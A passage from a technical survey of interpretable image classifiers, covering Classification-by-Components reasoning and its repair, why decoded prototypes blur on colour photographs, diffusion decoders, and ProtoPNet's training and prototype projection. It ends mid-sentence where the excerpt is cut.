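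The same paper reports 87.8% accuracy on bird photographs with negative reasoning and 28.6% with positive reasoning alone. That comparison probably overstates the value of negative reasoning, because PIP-Net also counts only the presence of parts and reached 84.3% with the same encoder. PIP-Net's weights can have a different total for each class, which gives it another way to break ties. Negative reasoning seems essential mainly when every class's weights must have the same total.

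### Nine components for ten digits

The experiment with nine whole-image components, in which the digit 1 had no component of its own, used an encoder of four convolutional layers. The model recognised a 1 mainly by its lack of resemblance to an 8, but this did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Accuracy averaged 99.32% over three runs, about the same as with ten components.

To show how the model does this, Saralajew and colleagues print a small matrix for each class next to the pictures of the components. The matrix has a column for each component and a row each for positive, indefinite and negative reasoning. A white square means a probability of one. The matrix for the 0 has a white square in the top row under the component that looks like a 0, and white squares in the middle row under all the others. In the matrix for the 1, the top row has only weak values under four components, and the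 strongest value is in the bottom row, under the component that looks like an 8. Like the weights of a decoded prototype, this matrix has to accompany the pictures.

One reviewer of the 2019 paper by Saralajew and colleagues objected that these components are not parts. According to the introduction, the method would break objects down into generic pieces, but the pictures show entire digits, much like prototypes. Another asked why the number of components was so close to the number of classes. Both points are fair for this experiment. A component as large as the input can contain a single stroke on a black background, but nothing in the training favours that, and a model with about as many components as classes can do well by giving each class its own component.

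### Eight patches of 7 by 7 pixels

Smaller components restrict what the model can learn, since a patch of 7 × 7 pixels cannot hold a whole digit. In another experiment on MNIST, Saralajew and colleagues gave the network eight such patches, hoping it would learn four quarter circles and four straight lines (one horizontal, one vertical and two diagonal). The patches came to resemble strokes, arcs and line endings. Together they have 392 pixel values, compared with 7,056 for nine whole-image components.

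The network now has to compare each patch with the image at 22 × 22 positions, because a 7 × 7 patch fits into a 28 × 28 image in that many ways. The encoder has only two layers and reduces a patch to a single cell and an image to 22 × 22 cells, so each cell depends on one window of 7 × 7 pixels. The receptive field is therefore as small as the picture of the component, which is not the case in ProtoPNet. The network computes the detection probability of every patch in every cell and keeps only the largest value in each block of 3 × 3 cells. This leaves a grid of 7 × 7 values for each of the eight patches. Each value covers a region of 9 × 9 pixels, and the exact position of the patch within that region is lost.

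A stroke at the top of the image means something different from the same stroke at the bottom, so each class has separate reasoning probabilities for every patch at each of the 49 positions. The network applies the class formula at each position i and takes a weighted average of the results:

p_c(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · p_c,ᵢ(x)

The pixel weights αᵢ add up to one and measure how much each position matters to the class. Each class also has two complete sets of reasoning probabilities, and only the higher-scoring set counts, so one class can cover two ways of writing a digit.

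The researchers trained one version that learned the pixel weights and one that fixed them all at 1/49. Both reached about 97.33% accuracy. They made roughly four times as many errors as the version with whole-image components (2.67% against 0.68%), although the weaker encoder may have caused some of them.

### Turning the evidence into pictures

To explain why the model classifies an image as a 4, a picture must show where each of the eight small patches counts and whether it counts by being present or absent. Saralajew and colleagues therefore divide the evidence into four parts. Below, r̄⁺ and r̄⁻ are the positive and negative reasoning probabilities divided by the denominator of the class formula.

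| | Patch detected | Patch not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Patch should be present | agreement, d·r̄⁺ | disagreement, (1 − d)·r̄⁺ |
| Patch should be absent | disagreement, d·r̄⁻ | agreement, (1 − d)·r̄⁻ |

For the digit 1 in the worked example, the vertical bar contributes 0.50 of agreement and 0.03 of disagreement, and the curve contributes 0.42 and 0.05. The four values add up to 1, with the agreements making up the score of 0.93 and the disagreements making up the remaining 0.07.

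In the patch model, each of the four quantities has a value for every patch at every position. Three procedures turn these values into images:

1. **Heatmap.** Enlarge the 7 × 7 grids to 28 × 28 by interpolation, add up the eight patches at each pixel, and display the totals as colours. A heatmap shows where the evidence lies, without showing which patch supplied it.
2. **Composite reconstruction.** Enlarge the grids to 22 × 22, which gives one value for every place where a patch fits. Multiply each patch by its value at each place and draw it there on an image that starts out black. Where patches overlap, the simplest choice is to add them. Finally, normalise the result so that it fits the range from black to white.
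3. **Overlay of pixel importance.** Enlarge the pixel weights of the class to 28 × 28 and divide them by the largest, so that the most important pixels have a value of one. Lay this map over the heatmap or the reconstruction to dim the places that hardly count. With fixed weights the map is uniform, so the step changes nothing.

A composite reconstruction is much easier to read than a heatmap because it consists of strokes and arcs, but it can mislead. If each picture is normalised on its own, weak evidence looks as bright as strong evidence, so the numbers should accompany the pictures. The grids are coarse, so a stroke may appear a pixel or two from where the patch matched. Agreement about absence is the most likely to confuse viewers, because its reconstruction shows strokes that the image does not and should not contain. For example, a bar across the top of a 4 in such a picture means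 that the bar is missing from the image and that the model counts its absence in favour of the 4.

### What the model has learned, and what it found in one image

The same procedures can show either what the model has learned about a class or the evidence behind one decision, depending on the detection values we use. The picture of the class uses ideal values, 1 for patches that should be present and 0 for patches that should be absent, so it is the same for every input. If we use the detections from an actual image instead, the picture shows the evidence behind that image's classification. The two pictures can look alike, but a perfect 4 in the picture of the class does not mean that a particular image contained one.

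Saralajew and colleagues demonstrate both kinds of picture on an adversarial image, one changed so slightly that a person hardly notices but enough to make the classifier fail. They altered a handwritten 4 with the boundary attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Both versions of the patch model classified the altered 4 as a 9, though they reached that answer in different ways.

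In the version with trainable pixel weights, the learned pictures of the 4 show little more than that it should have a corner on the left and no stroke at the top or bottom. The pictures of the 9 are similar, except that the stroke at the top should be present. The original image fitted the rule for a 4 perfectly and scored 1. The attack brightened a few pixels near the top, which changed a single value in the detection grid. In the pictures for the altered image, the top region is highlighted as disagreeing with the 4 and agreeing with the 9, and the model gives both classes similar scores. A softmax would have made it harder to see that the altered image still fits the rule for a 4 fairly well.

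The learned pictures show two classes separated by one stroke, so they would have revealed this weakness before any attack. This is a reason to produce them for every pair of classes the model might confuse, and to look for rules that differ at only one or two places.

The same trick could not have worked with fixed pixel weights, because each position contributes 1/49 of the score, so changing the detections at one position can move a class's score by at most 0.02. But the original 4 scored only about 0.8, because it did not match the learned shape everywhere, and the attack could lower the score further by adding faint noise over the whole background. The disagreement pictures show that the upper part of the 4 is no longer clearly detected and that weak signs of strokes appear at the top and bottom.

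Both versions were highly sensitive to background changes, so spreading the evidence over the whole image did not make the model robust. The pictures show which patches and positions led to the mistake, but not why the encoder gives a few faint pixels nearly the same code as a pen stroke. A person looking at the altered image would not confuse the two.

### A tidy picture partly reflects a constraint

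The two versions are equally accurate, but a person choosing by the pictures would almost certainly prefer the version with fixed weights. Its composite reconstructions show complete digits, and its pictures of what must be absent make sense, such as one showing that a 4 must have no stroke across the top. The pictures from the version with trainable weights show isolated fragments.

The difference arises because trainable weights let the model put most of its weight on a few positions that are enough to tell the digits apart, and training then doesn't reward using the others. When all 49 positions have the same fixed weight, a class can only score near 1 if its rule fits the image at every position, so the model has to learn the entire shape, including the parts it doesn't need to tell the digits apart.

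The pictures of whole digits accurately show that the model with fixed weights uses the whole shape. But they are not evidence that a classifier needs the whole shape, or that a model would learn it without fixed weights. A tidy picture reflects the designer's constraint as well as the data, so it is worth training a model both with and without such a constraint before drawing conclusions from its pictures. The untidy fragments show how little of a digit is enough to classify 97% of the test images correctly.

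The constraint also has drawbacks. The model can no longer ignore regions of the image, although allowing it to do so was one of the main reasons for introducing indefinite reasoning. All classes also start from a rather high score, because different digits often overlap by around 50% on a 7 × 7 grid. A score of 0.6 may therefore mean very little, and only the lead over the other classes is informative.

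### Full confidence from almost no evidence

In the 2024 paper, Saralajew and colleagues identified a flaw in the class formula. Halving all the positive and negative values in the worked example lowers the bar's r⁺ from 0.9 to 0.45 and the curve's r⁻ from 0.8 to 0.4. Their indefinite values rise to 0.55 and 0.6, so each row still adds up to one. The numerator is now 0.7875 and the denominator 0.85, but the score is still 0.93.

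Dividing by 100 instead of 2 makes the problem obvious. The bar then has a positive value of 0.009 and the curve a negative value of 0.008. These values mean that each component is irrelevant to the digit 1 with a probability of more than 99%, yet the score remains 0.93. If the bar detection were exactly 1 and the curve detection exactly 0, the score would be 1 despite almost no evidence.

The algebra is correct. The score is the probability that the image agrees with the class given that the components matter, and a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is. The formula therefore doesn't support reading a score of 0.93 as confidence in the answer, though people will naturally read it that way.

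The problem is not visible in the pictures either. Heatmaps and composite reconstructions use r̄⁺ and r̄⁻, which already include the division, so they look the same for values of 0.9 and 0.009. The difference appears only in the matrix of reasoning probabilities. The patch model divides separately at each position, so a position where every patch is almost certainly irrelevant still contributes its full pixel weight. The version with fixed weights therefore cannot ignore a region.

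Saralajew and colleagues say the flaw also makes the model hard to train. Many different settings give the same output, so the best solution isn't unique, and training often ends with a poor one.

### The repair

In the repaired model, importance is no longer a separate probability for each component. Instead, each class has a total importance of 1 to divide among all the components. Component k receives a share bₖ, and rₖ is the probability that it must be present rather than absent. The formula becomes

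p_c(x) = Σₖ bₖ · [rₖ·dₖ(x) + (1 − rₖ)·(1 − dₖ(x))], where Σₖ bₖ = 1

In the worked example, the bar gets a share of 0.53 with r = 1, the curve a share of 0.47 with r = 0, and the serif a share of 0. The score is 0.93, as before. If the shares of the bar and the curve are halved, the serif, the only other component, must take the remaining 0.5. Its detection is 0.5, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 whatever its r, and the score falls to 0.71. Reducing the share of a class's good evidence always increases the share of something else.

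The repair doesn't enlarge the set of rules a class can learn. Dividing the old values by their total always gives valid shares, and with these the new formula gives every image the same score as the old one. The repair removes only the redundant scale, so any gain in accuracy must come from easier training.

To measure the gain, Saralajew and colleagues trained both models on MNIST without an encoder, comparing images pixel by pixel. Each model had 20 components and two sets of reasoning values per class. They tried ordinary distance and tangent distance, which allows for small deformations by storing each component as a base image plus 12 learned directions in which it can change. The distance is then measured to the closest image that these changes can produce. Accuracy was as follows:

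| Distance | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 70.0% | 77.6% |
| Squared Euclidean | 81.8% | 87.4% |
| Tangent | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Squared tangent | 95.0% | 95.9% |

The repair helps considerably when the comparison is crude, but hardly at all when it is more flexible. These results come from models without an encoder, so they do not show that the 2019 networks, which were more than 99% accurate, had learned poor solutions. The flaw in interpretation still applies to those networks because they use the same formula.

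Looking at the components helped to explain the lowest accuracy. In the original model with Euclidean distance, several components were identical copies of a 0, and none represented a 4, 5, 8 or 9. The reasoning values for these four digits were almost the same, so the model was more or less guessing among them. A model that always recognised the other six digits and guessed among these four would score about 70%, which is close to the measured accuracy. The pictures were useful for debugging because they showed at once which digits were missing.

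The repaired model learned separate components for different ways of writing a 5, though it still produced some repeats. In the original model's matrices, the three values for each component add up to 100%, whereas in the repaired model's matrices, the positive and negative values of all the components together add up to 100%. Each value in the repaired model is therefore that component's share of the decision, and an irrelevant component has a value near zero.

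The score is now exactly 1 only if every component with a share is either required and fully present or forbidden and fully absent. Saralajew and colleagues say this is why the model concentrates on a few components without an extra penalty, because a clear lead for the correct class favours clear-cut rules.

The repaired model can also learn patches. In one experiment, the researchers again used components of 7 × 7 pixels, this time without an encoder and with a tangent distance that had four directions of change. The two sets of reasoning values for the digit 7 separated the American and European ways of writing it, although nobody had labelled the difference. The American 7 requires a corner at the upper right and the absence of two round shapes, which probably helps to rule out a 9. The European 7 requires a crossing like the one made by its middle bar, a line ending on the left, a shape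 like an upside-down T and the absence of curves.

This model compares pixels directly, so a person can follow the whole calculation, which is impossible with an encoder. The displayed patches are still incomplete. Each picture shows only the base patch, but the component also matches the variants that its four directions of change allow. The pictures also don't show that a patch can match anywhere in the image, since the model keeps only its best match. A box around the middle bar of a 7 shows where the crossing was found in that image, but the class rule would accept a crossing anywhere else.

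## Why greyscale digits give clear pictures and colour photographs do not

The clearest pictures of prototypes and components all come from handwritten digits. On photographs, the same methods tend to give blurred shapes, odd colours or pictures that look like ordinary training images. Photographs differ from digits most obviously in colour, but also in pose, background, size and variety within a class, and any of these differences could contribute. Researchers have tried these methods on enough image collections to separate some of the causes.

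### The evidence from cars, animals and traffic signs

The problem is mild in Li and colleagues' colour images of cars. The decoded prototypes are recognisable, but all 11 have the same average colour, even though the training cars' average colours vary.

Gautam and colleagues offer the best comparison because they trained one design, ProtoVAE, on five image datasets. Its prototypes blur most on CIFAR-10. The researchers admit that with three prototypes per class, the automobile prototypes are hard to recognise as cars. With 20 per class, cars are visible in several orientations. Raising the weight of the reconstruction error from 0.1 to 10 also helped, producing cars of different colours and more detailed aeroplanes, horses and trucks. Despite the blur, ProtoVAE was 84.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.9% for a plain classifier with the same encoder.

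Sandoval-Segura and Lawson had similar trouble with CIFAR-FS, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs. In their AutoProtoNet, a prototype is the average of the codes of a few example images, five in the pictures they show. They found the decoded prototypes generally too blurry to help a person judge whether the model had learned a class well enough, and they partly blamed the low resolution. Resolution can't be the whole reason, because MNIST digits have even fewer pixels, although it takes more pixels to show a bird clearly than a digit.

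Chen and colleagues say that Li and colleagues' decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes on natural images. They make this claim when comparing ProtoPNet with earlier work and do not support it with an experiment there. But three of them had helped design the decoder, so they presumably knew its limits from experience.

Reviewers of the 2019 paper by Saralajew and colleagues had similar doubts about learned components. One found it easy to match each component to a digit, but thought that on general images the components looked like training examples instead of generic parts. Another argued that parts are unusually easy to detect on MNIST, where even a single pixel may be enough, and did not see how the method was relevant to CIFAR-10 or to GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. A third suspected that the model might simply cluster the data and store each cluster's centre as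 a template, which would work well when there are few classes.

The main text of the published paper has no results for either of those two collections. For colour images, Saralajew and colleagues used ImageNet. Each component there is a block of 2 × 2 latent cells with 2,048 numbers per cell, which they display as a crop from a training photograph. The ImageNet results therefore do not show whether components learned as pixels would be recognisable on photographs.

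### Squared error rewards the average

Squared error can average away a shirt's stripes, and it affects colour in the same way. Suppose a code specifies a car's angle but not its colour. Half the cars are red, with red, green and blue values of (200, 0, 0), and half are blue, with values of (0, 0, 200). If the decoder always paints the car red, its squared error per pixel is 0 for the red cars and 200² + 200² = 80,000 for the blue ones, or 40,000 on average. If it always paints the car purple, with values of (100, 0, 100), the error is 100² + 100² = 20,000 for every car. Training therefore favours purple, although no car in the collection is purple.

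The same averaging happens in greyscale, but it is harder to see. A standard conversion to grey multiplies the red value by 0.299 and the blue value by 0.114. The red car becomes a grey of 60, the blue car a grey of 23 and the purple car a grey of 41, so the purple car looks like any other dark car. The average of two greys is always a grey that a real object could have, which is not always true of colours. Displaying a colour prototype in greyscale would make it look more natural but no more accurate.

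Digits also give clear pictures because their strokes overlap across images. If a vertical white stroke covers columns 10 to 12 in half of the images and columns 11 to 13 in the other half, the average has white in columns 11 and 12 and mid-grey in columns 10 and 13. It still looks like one stroke, with softer edges. If the second stroke covers columns 16 to 18 instead, the average shows two separate grey strokes, which match neither original. Greyscale does not prevent this, but it rarely happens on MNIST because the digits are centred and different prototypes can represent different slants and loops.

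Averaging also explains why both changes to ProtoVAE helped. Each prototype stands for fewer and more similar images when there are more prototypes per class. A heavier reconstruction term forces the code to keep more of what distinguishes the images, so fewer different images share a region of latent space. Gautam and colleagues name the fixed number of prototypes per class as their model's main limitation, since a 4 varies more than a 1. *ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, 2026) also builds a prototype model on a variational autoencoder, with a mixture of Gaussians in the latent space. Its prototypes spread evenly over the data and differ within a class where the data require it.

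Some decoded prototypes are not averages, however. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) examined the prototypes of Li and colleagues and found a 7 with small, uncommon irregularities and a handbag whose handle was unusually short compared with about 100 handbags from the collection. These prototypes probably lie close to the code of a single image, as the R₁ term in the loss encourages.

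The average colour of the cars is unlikely to be due to the code being too small. Based on the layer sizes that Li and colleagues give, each car is encoded as 13 × 13 × 10 = 1,690 numbers, and a single paint colour needs only three.

### What the classifier leaves out

When a classifier's encoder discards a detail, the decoder has to fill it in from what is usual in the training images. Schneider and Vlachos devised a way to identify the discarded details. They freeze a trained classifier and train a decoder to reconstruct the input image from the output of one of its layers. Since either the classifier or the decoder could cause a poor reconstruction, they also train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, solely to reconstruct images. If a detail appears in the reference reconstruction but not in the one decoded from the classifier, the classifier has discarded it. If both reconstructions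 lack it, the decoder or the size of the encoder's output may be the cause.

On Fashion-MNIST, the reference autoencoder reproduces the grey tones of handbags but the decoder attached to the classifier does not, so the classifier does not rely on those tones. Neither reproduces fine texture, so the missing texture does not show whether the classifier uses it. The decoder of Li and colleagues might likewise have lost the texture of the garments whether or not their classifier used it, though the networks differ.

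The colour examples come from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For a photograph of a tree on a white sandy beach, the picture decoded from the classifier's top layer keeps the blue sky but replaces the sand with greenery, and the branches point downwards, as on a more typical palm. A pale lion gets more vivid colours. The classifier misclassified a photograph of a black girl. In the decoded pictures, her fluffy hair turns into a more common style at one layer, her skin colour changes at the next, and the top layer's picture shows a white woman. Schneider and Vlachos read these changes as a record of how the classifier transforms the image. They could also mean that the layer no longer specifies hair or skin colour and the decoder has filled in the most common ones, and we can't tell which from the picture alone.

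The average reconstruction errors give an idea of how much each cause contributes. These are for the layer before the last, with two types of encoder:

| Collection | Decoded from VGG classifier | VGG reference | Decoded from ResNet classifier | ResNet reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.139 | 0.012 | 0.0148 | 0.0004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.109 | 0.017 | 0.0222 | 0.0006 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.057 | 0.002 |

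With VGG, the reference autoencoder's reconstruction error is less than a tenth of the classifier's on digits, but more than half on CIFAR-100. Much of the blur on photographs would therefore remain even if the encoder had learned only to reconstruct. With ResNet, which shrinks the image less before its last layer, the reference reconstructs all three collections nearly perfectly, so almost all the error comes from what the classifier has discarded. Because neither explanation holds for every network, anyone who wants to attribute a missing detail to the classifier needs a reference autoencoder of the same design.

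Learning to classify seems to contribute little to the blur in AutoProtoNet's prototypes. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson also decoded prototypes from an autoencoder that was never trained to classify, and these were of about the same quality. Averaging the codes of five different photographs and decoding the result with a decoder trained on squared error is probably enough to cause the blur.

Training a classifier does remove information, though. In another experiment, which used Fashion-MNIST and measured error on a different scale, Schneider and Vlachos attached a decoder to an encoder with random weights and got an error of 5.4. The error rose to 6.1 after 64 rounds of training the encoder as a classifier. The reference autoencoder had an error of 3.3.

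A picture that is less like the original can still contain more of the information needed to identify the class. Schneider and Vlachos trained new classifiers on the reconstructed CIFAR-100 images. The classifiers reached 60.2% accuracy with pictures decoded from the ResNet layer in the table, against 53.2% with the reference pictures, which were closer to the originals. At the last layer, the reference pictures gave the better result (50.8% against 38.9%), probably because so little of each image is left there.

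### Black as absence and black as a colour

In an MNIST image, a pixel value of zero means no ink, which makes the composite reconstructions of a Classification-by-Components network possible. A patch that contains a stroke brightens the pixels where the stroke is and leaves the others unchanged, so several patches can form a digit together without erasing one another.

A patch of a photograph has no empty pixels, and black may be a crow's feathers, a tyre or a shadow. Suppose we draw a dark wing with a value of (20, 20, 20) over a sky of (120, 170, 230). Adding the two gives (140, 190, 250), a slightly brighter sky with no wing. Averaging them gives (70, 95, 125), a dull blue that matches neither. The wing should hide the sky, so the correct value is (20, 20, 20). To produce it, a program needs information that a square patch of colour values does not contain, namely which pixels belong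 to the wing and that the wing is in front.

This matters most for pictures of evidence from absence. For a digit, a white stroke on black shows a stroke that should be missing. It is hard to think of an equally simple picture of, say, a white throat that should be missing from a photograph, because the patch would also have to show something in the throat's place.

The black background also helps decoders, because a decoder that outputs black around the edge of a digit image is nearly always right. The edge of a photograph usually shows surroundings that change from one image to the next.

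### Pose, background and the number of pixels

Cars in photographs vary in direction, colour and background. Just eight directions, six colours and ten backgrounds give 480 combinations, while a class may have 10 prototypes. Most combinations will therefore have no prototype of their own, so the decoder has to average over some of the differences.

The background can even determine how a model groups images. In *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024) trained variational autoencoders with learned prototypes, using no class labels, and then classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in latent space. With 500 prototypes, this method correctly classified 98.1% of MNIST digits but only 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images. The researchers suggest that a model without labels may separate images with blue backgrounds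 from those with green ones, instead of learning the subtle differences between deer and horses.

ProtoVAE is trained with labels, but its reconstruction term still rewards a code that captures large areas of colour. Judging by the nearest training images, one of its CIFAR-10 prototypes stands for white dogs on a darker background, whereas a viewer would probably expect it to stand for a kind of dog.

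The number of input values matters less than we might expect. The table compares it with the length of the code from which the decoder works:

| Model | Collection | Input values | Numbers in the code | Ratio | Decoded prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | MNIST | 784 | 40 | 20 | sharp |
| Li and colleagues | colour cars | 12,288 | 1,690 | 7 | recognisable, all one colour |
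| Gautam and colleagues | QuickDraw (grey) | 784 | 512 | 1.5 | blurred with few prototypes |
| Gautam and colleagues | SVHN (colour) | 3,072 | 512 | 6 | readable digits |
| Gautam and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (colour) | 3,072 | 512 | 6 | very blurred |
| Sandoval-Segura and Lawson | CIFAR-FS (colour) | 3,072 | 256 | 12 | too blurred to help |

The MNIST digits are sharp even though their code is the most compressed, at forty numbers per image. Forty are enough because digits vary in only a few ways, such as slant, thickness and the shape of a loop. The QuickDraw sketches are the same size and have more than twelve times as many numbers, but they still blur because people draw a cat in many more ways than they write a 6.

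### Testing whether colour is the cause

SVHN is the best evidence that colour is not the main problem. Its images have the same size and number of colour values as those of CIFAR-10, and the code has the same length. Gautam and colleagues used 5 prototypes per class for SVHN and 10 for CIFAR-10. Yet the digits in the SVHN prototypes are readable, and reconstructions of ordinary test images are crisper on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. The comparison is imperfect because the SVHN encoder had eight convolutional layers and the CIFAR-10 encoder had four.

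A second difference, which the researchers mention only in their training details, is that they randomly altered the CIFAR-10 images during training, but not those in SVHN or the grey collections. They cropped the images, mirrored half of them and changed their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Random hues make colour a less reliable cue for the classifier and give the decoder more colours to average over. Some of the blur and dullness on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the training procedure.

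House-number photographs often contain neighbouring digits, but ProtoVAE's SVHN prototypes show only the digit that determines the class. Gautam and colleagues count this in favour of ProtoVAE over ProtoPNet, whose prototype images include the neighbours. But averaging the photographs would have much the same effect, because the labelled digit is always near the middle, while the neighbours change from image to image and blur into the background. A clean picture of one digit is therefore weak evidence that the classifier does not use the others.

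Colour photographs of faces also decode quite well. Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoVAE to distinguish men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, at a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. The model was 98.2% accurate, with 20 prototypes for each class. The decoded faces differ visibly in hairstyle, skin colour, age and smile, and one wears sunglasses, but the backgrounds are blurred. The researchers say that the features in focus are the more important ones, but alignment explains the pattern at least as well. The standard version of CelebA places the eyes at nearly the same position in every portrait, so an average of many portraits still looks like a face, but the backgrounds vary and blur together.

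One of the male prototypes looked out of place, and its vector lay among the codes of women. Gautam and colleagues assume it helps the model recognise men with long hair. Even at this size and in colour, a picture can evidently be clear enough to reveal a strange prototype.

Greyscale images do not always give clear pictures either. The Fashion-MNIST garments are smooth, and the QuickDraw sketches are blurred. Zhang and colleagues made MNIST harder by flipping pixels so that each digit became more like another digit chosen at random. At the strongest setting, the accuracy of the model with 500 prototypes fell from 98.1% to 67.9%, although the images were still black and white.

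Greyscale is a rough sign of simplicity only because the usual greyscale datasets also have centred subjects and plain backgrounds. It would be a poor guide for greyscale photographs of street scenes. Colour itself adds a smaller difficulty, because it can also vary within a class and an averaged colour looks wrong more easily than an averaged grey.

Two experiments would test this explanation. The first is to train the same model on CIFAR-10 in colour and in grey, changing nothing else. If the explanation is right, the grey horses should look more natural than the coloured ones, but their legs should be no clearer. The second is to give each MNIST digit a random colour. The decoded shapes should stay sharp while their colours drift towards an average.

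### Training images recovered from a classifier

One result appears to contradict this. Mehmanchi, Nouri and Sabokrou (2023), in *Revealing Model Biases*, recovered training images from the weights of trained classifiers. The CIFAR-10 images matched their originals more closely than the MNIST digits did. They measured the match by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small regions and equals 1 for identical images. The ten best matches averaged 0.5182 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1862 on MNIST.

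The recovery method, which Haim and colleagues published in 2022, relies on a property of certain networks. If training continues long enough, the weights θ approach, up to scale, a sum of contributions from individual training images:

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of image xᵢ, ∇f(xᵢ) describes how the network's output for that image changes with the weights, and λᵢ is zero for all images except those closest to the boundary between the classes. The algorithm starts with arbitrary images and adjusts them until their contributions add up to the actual weights.

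Part of the gap between the scores comes from SSIM itself. For pixel values between 0 and 1, one of its factors compares the mean brightness a of a region with the mean brightness b of its copy:

(2ab + 0.0001) / (a² + b² + 0.0001)

If a region of a photograph has a brightness of 0.5 and its copy has 0.6, the brightness factor in SSIM is 0.98. If a background with a brightness of 0 is reconstructed as 0.1, the error is just as large but the factor is 0.01. A faintly grey background is therefore enough to give an easily readable digit a very low score. Mehmanchi and colleagues noticed that the digits were reconstructed well but the background was not, and they warn against relying on SSIM for MNIST. They also suggest that a network has to learn more complex features for CIFAR-10, which would allow the algorithm to recover more of the pixels.

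The task is also quite different from decoding a prototype. The algorithm searches for individual images, so there is no group to average over. The classifiers were small, fully connected networks trained on only 500 images to distinguish animals from vehicles, or odd digits from even ones. Training continued well after they classified all those images correctly. The CIFAR-10 network had ample capacity to memorise its training images, with about 4.1 million weights for 1.5 million pixel values. The scores cover only the ten best matches, because most of the recovered images were poor.

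The experiment fits the averaging explanation better than it first appears to. Colour pictures can be recognisable when the target is a single photograph, but they become harder to recognise when one vector has to represent many photographs.

### Sharper pictures from stronger generators

A stronger generator can draw one plausible image instead of the average. Diffusion models, currently the most common kind, learn to remove noise from images. They create a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, while an additional input steers the result. Given the code from the car example, a well-trained diffusion decoder would draw about half of its cars red and half blue, and none purple. Each picture would look realistic, but the colour would be wrong half the time. The average squared error would be 40,000, twice that of the purple car.

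*Patronus* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a prototype network and needs no extra annotations. The network compares patches of an image with learned prototypes, and the resulting activations steer the diffusion model. *Patronus* tests what the prototypes mean on CelebA and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, by regenerating images from their activations, pushing activations beyond the values observed in the data, and moving gradually from one image's activations to another's. In one example on the project page, an X-ray of a 75-year-old woman without an enlarged heart turns into that of a 27-year-old man with one. The method can also show when a pattern emerges as noise is removed and, according to the abstract, whether the model has learned unwanted correlations.

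*Patronus* explains a generator, which makes its pictures easier to trust. The prototype activations help produce the image, so if changing one activation adds a smile, that prototype does influence smiles in the generated images. A classifier makes its decision without generating an image, so a diffusion decoder attached afterwards may add a smile that has no effect on the classification. *Patronus* says that its way of visualising prototypes carries over to other prototype models, but in a classifier we would also need to check that the visualised features affect the decision.

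A less powerful decoder can also be trained to match the classifier more closely. Schneider and Vlachos added a second term to their decoder's loss, which penalises pictures that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. With VGG and a weight of 0.9 on this term, the classification loss on the decoded pictures fell from 4.4 to 0.75, while the reconstruction error rose only from 7.49 to 8.35. The handles of the handbags also became more uniform as the weight increased. With a weight of 1, which removed the reconstruction term, the classification loss fell to zero but the pictures were unrecognisable, so a low classification loss does not show that a person will understand a picture.

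To find out where the sharp details in a generated picture come from, we can keep the prototype's vector fixed and generate, say, 20 images from different starting noise. If the car's paint varies between images, the vector doesn't specify it and the generator supplied it. If a detail stays the same, it may come from the prototype, but it may also come from the generator's training. A generator trained on images that nearly always show cars on tarmac will produce tarmac whatever the vector contains. Generating images from several other car prototypes helps to identify such details, because tarmac that appears with every prototype is not evidence about any one of them.

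It is also better to show a viewer several of these images than only the most attractive one. Their average would be close to the blurred picture that a squared-error decoder produces, so the set contains much the same information in a more legible form. A row of red and blue cars shows that the colour is not fixed. Averaging them into a single purple car suggests a colour that none of the cars had, while a single red car looks so convincing that viewers are unlikely to question its colour.

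## Showing a prototype as a patch of a training photograph

A crop from a training photograph needs no decoder, so averaging can't blur it and a generator can't add details to it. The difficulty is connecting the crop to the prototype's vector. In ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues train the prototypes to lie near latent patches of training photographs, then move each prototype onto the nearest patch.

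### Learning prototypes that resemble real patches

ProtoPNet's training has three stages, which the designer can repeat:

1. Train the encoder and the prototypes together while keeping the final layer's weights fixed.
2. Project each prototype onto the nearest latent patch of a training photograph of its class.
3. Freeze the encoder and the prototypes, and adjust the final layer's weights.

The loss in the first stage is E + λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep, where E is the classification error. The cluster term Clst and the separation term Sep are

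Clst = average over training images of the smallest ‖z − p‖² between a latent patch z of the image and a prototype p of its own class

Sep = −(average over training images of the smallest ‖z − p‖² between a latent patch z of the image and a prototype p of any other class)

A photograph of a woodpecker has 49 latent patches and its species has 10 prototypes, which gives 490 distances, but only the smallest enters Clst. Minimising this term brings at least one patch of every photograph close to at least one prototype of the right species. Sep has a minus sign, so minimising it pushes the photograph away from the closest of the 1,990 prototypes of other species.

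The crops tend to show what distinguishes a species, which may not be what is most typical of it. If a prototype stood for a plain brown wing, photographs of many other species would match it, and this would raise the loss through Sep. The fixed weight of −0.5 between a prototype and the other species would also raise the loss, through E.

Clst, like R₂ in the digit network of Li and colleagues, draws each image towards a prototype. ProtoPNet has no counterpart to R₁, which draws each prototype towards an image, so a prototype can be some distance from every real patch when the first stage ends, and projection then moves it onto one.

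### Projection and what the theorem guarantees

The bird collection has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species, so projection replaces each prototype with one of roughly 1,470 latent patches. The prototype and that patch are then the same vector, so the distance between them is zero and the similarity score is the highest the formula allows.

Moving the prototypes changes their similarity to every other image, so it could also change predictions. The theorem of Chen and colleagues limits this change for an image that the network classified correctly before projection. It has these conditions:

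- The image's nearest patch to each prototype stays the same after projection.
- Each prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance from that nearest patch, and the prototypes of the correct class are already fairly close to the image.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m.
- The final layer has a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and 0 between it and every other class.

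A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how far the prototypes may move. Under these conditions, the score of the correct class falls by at most
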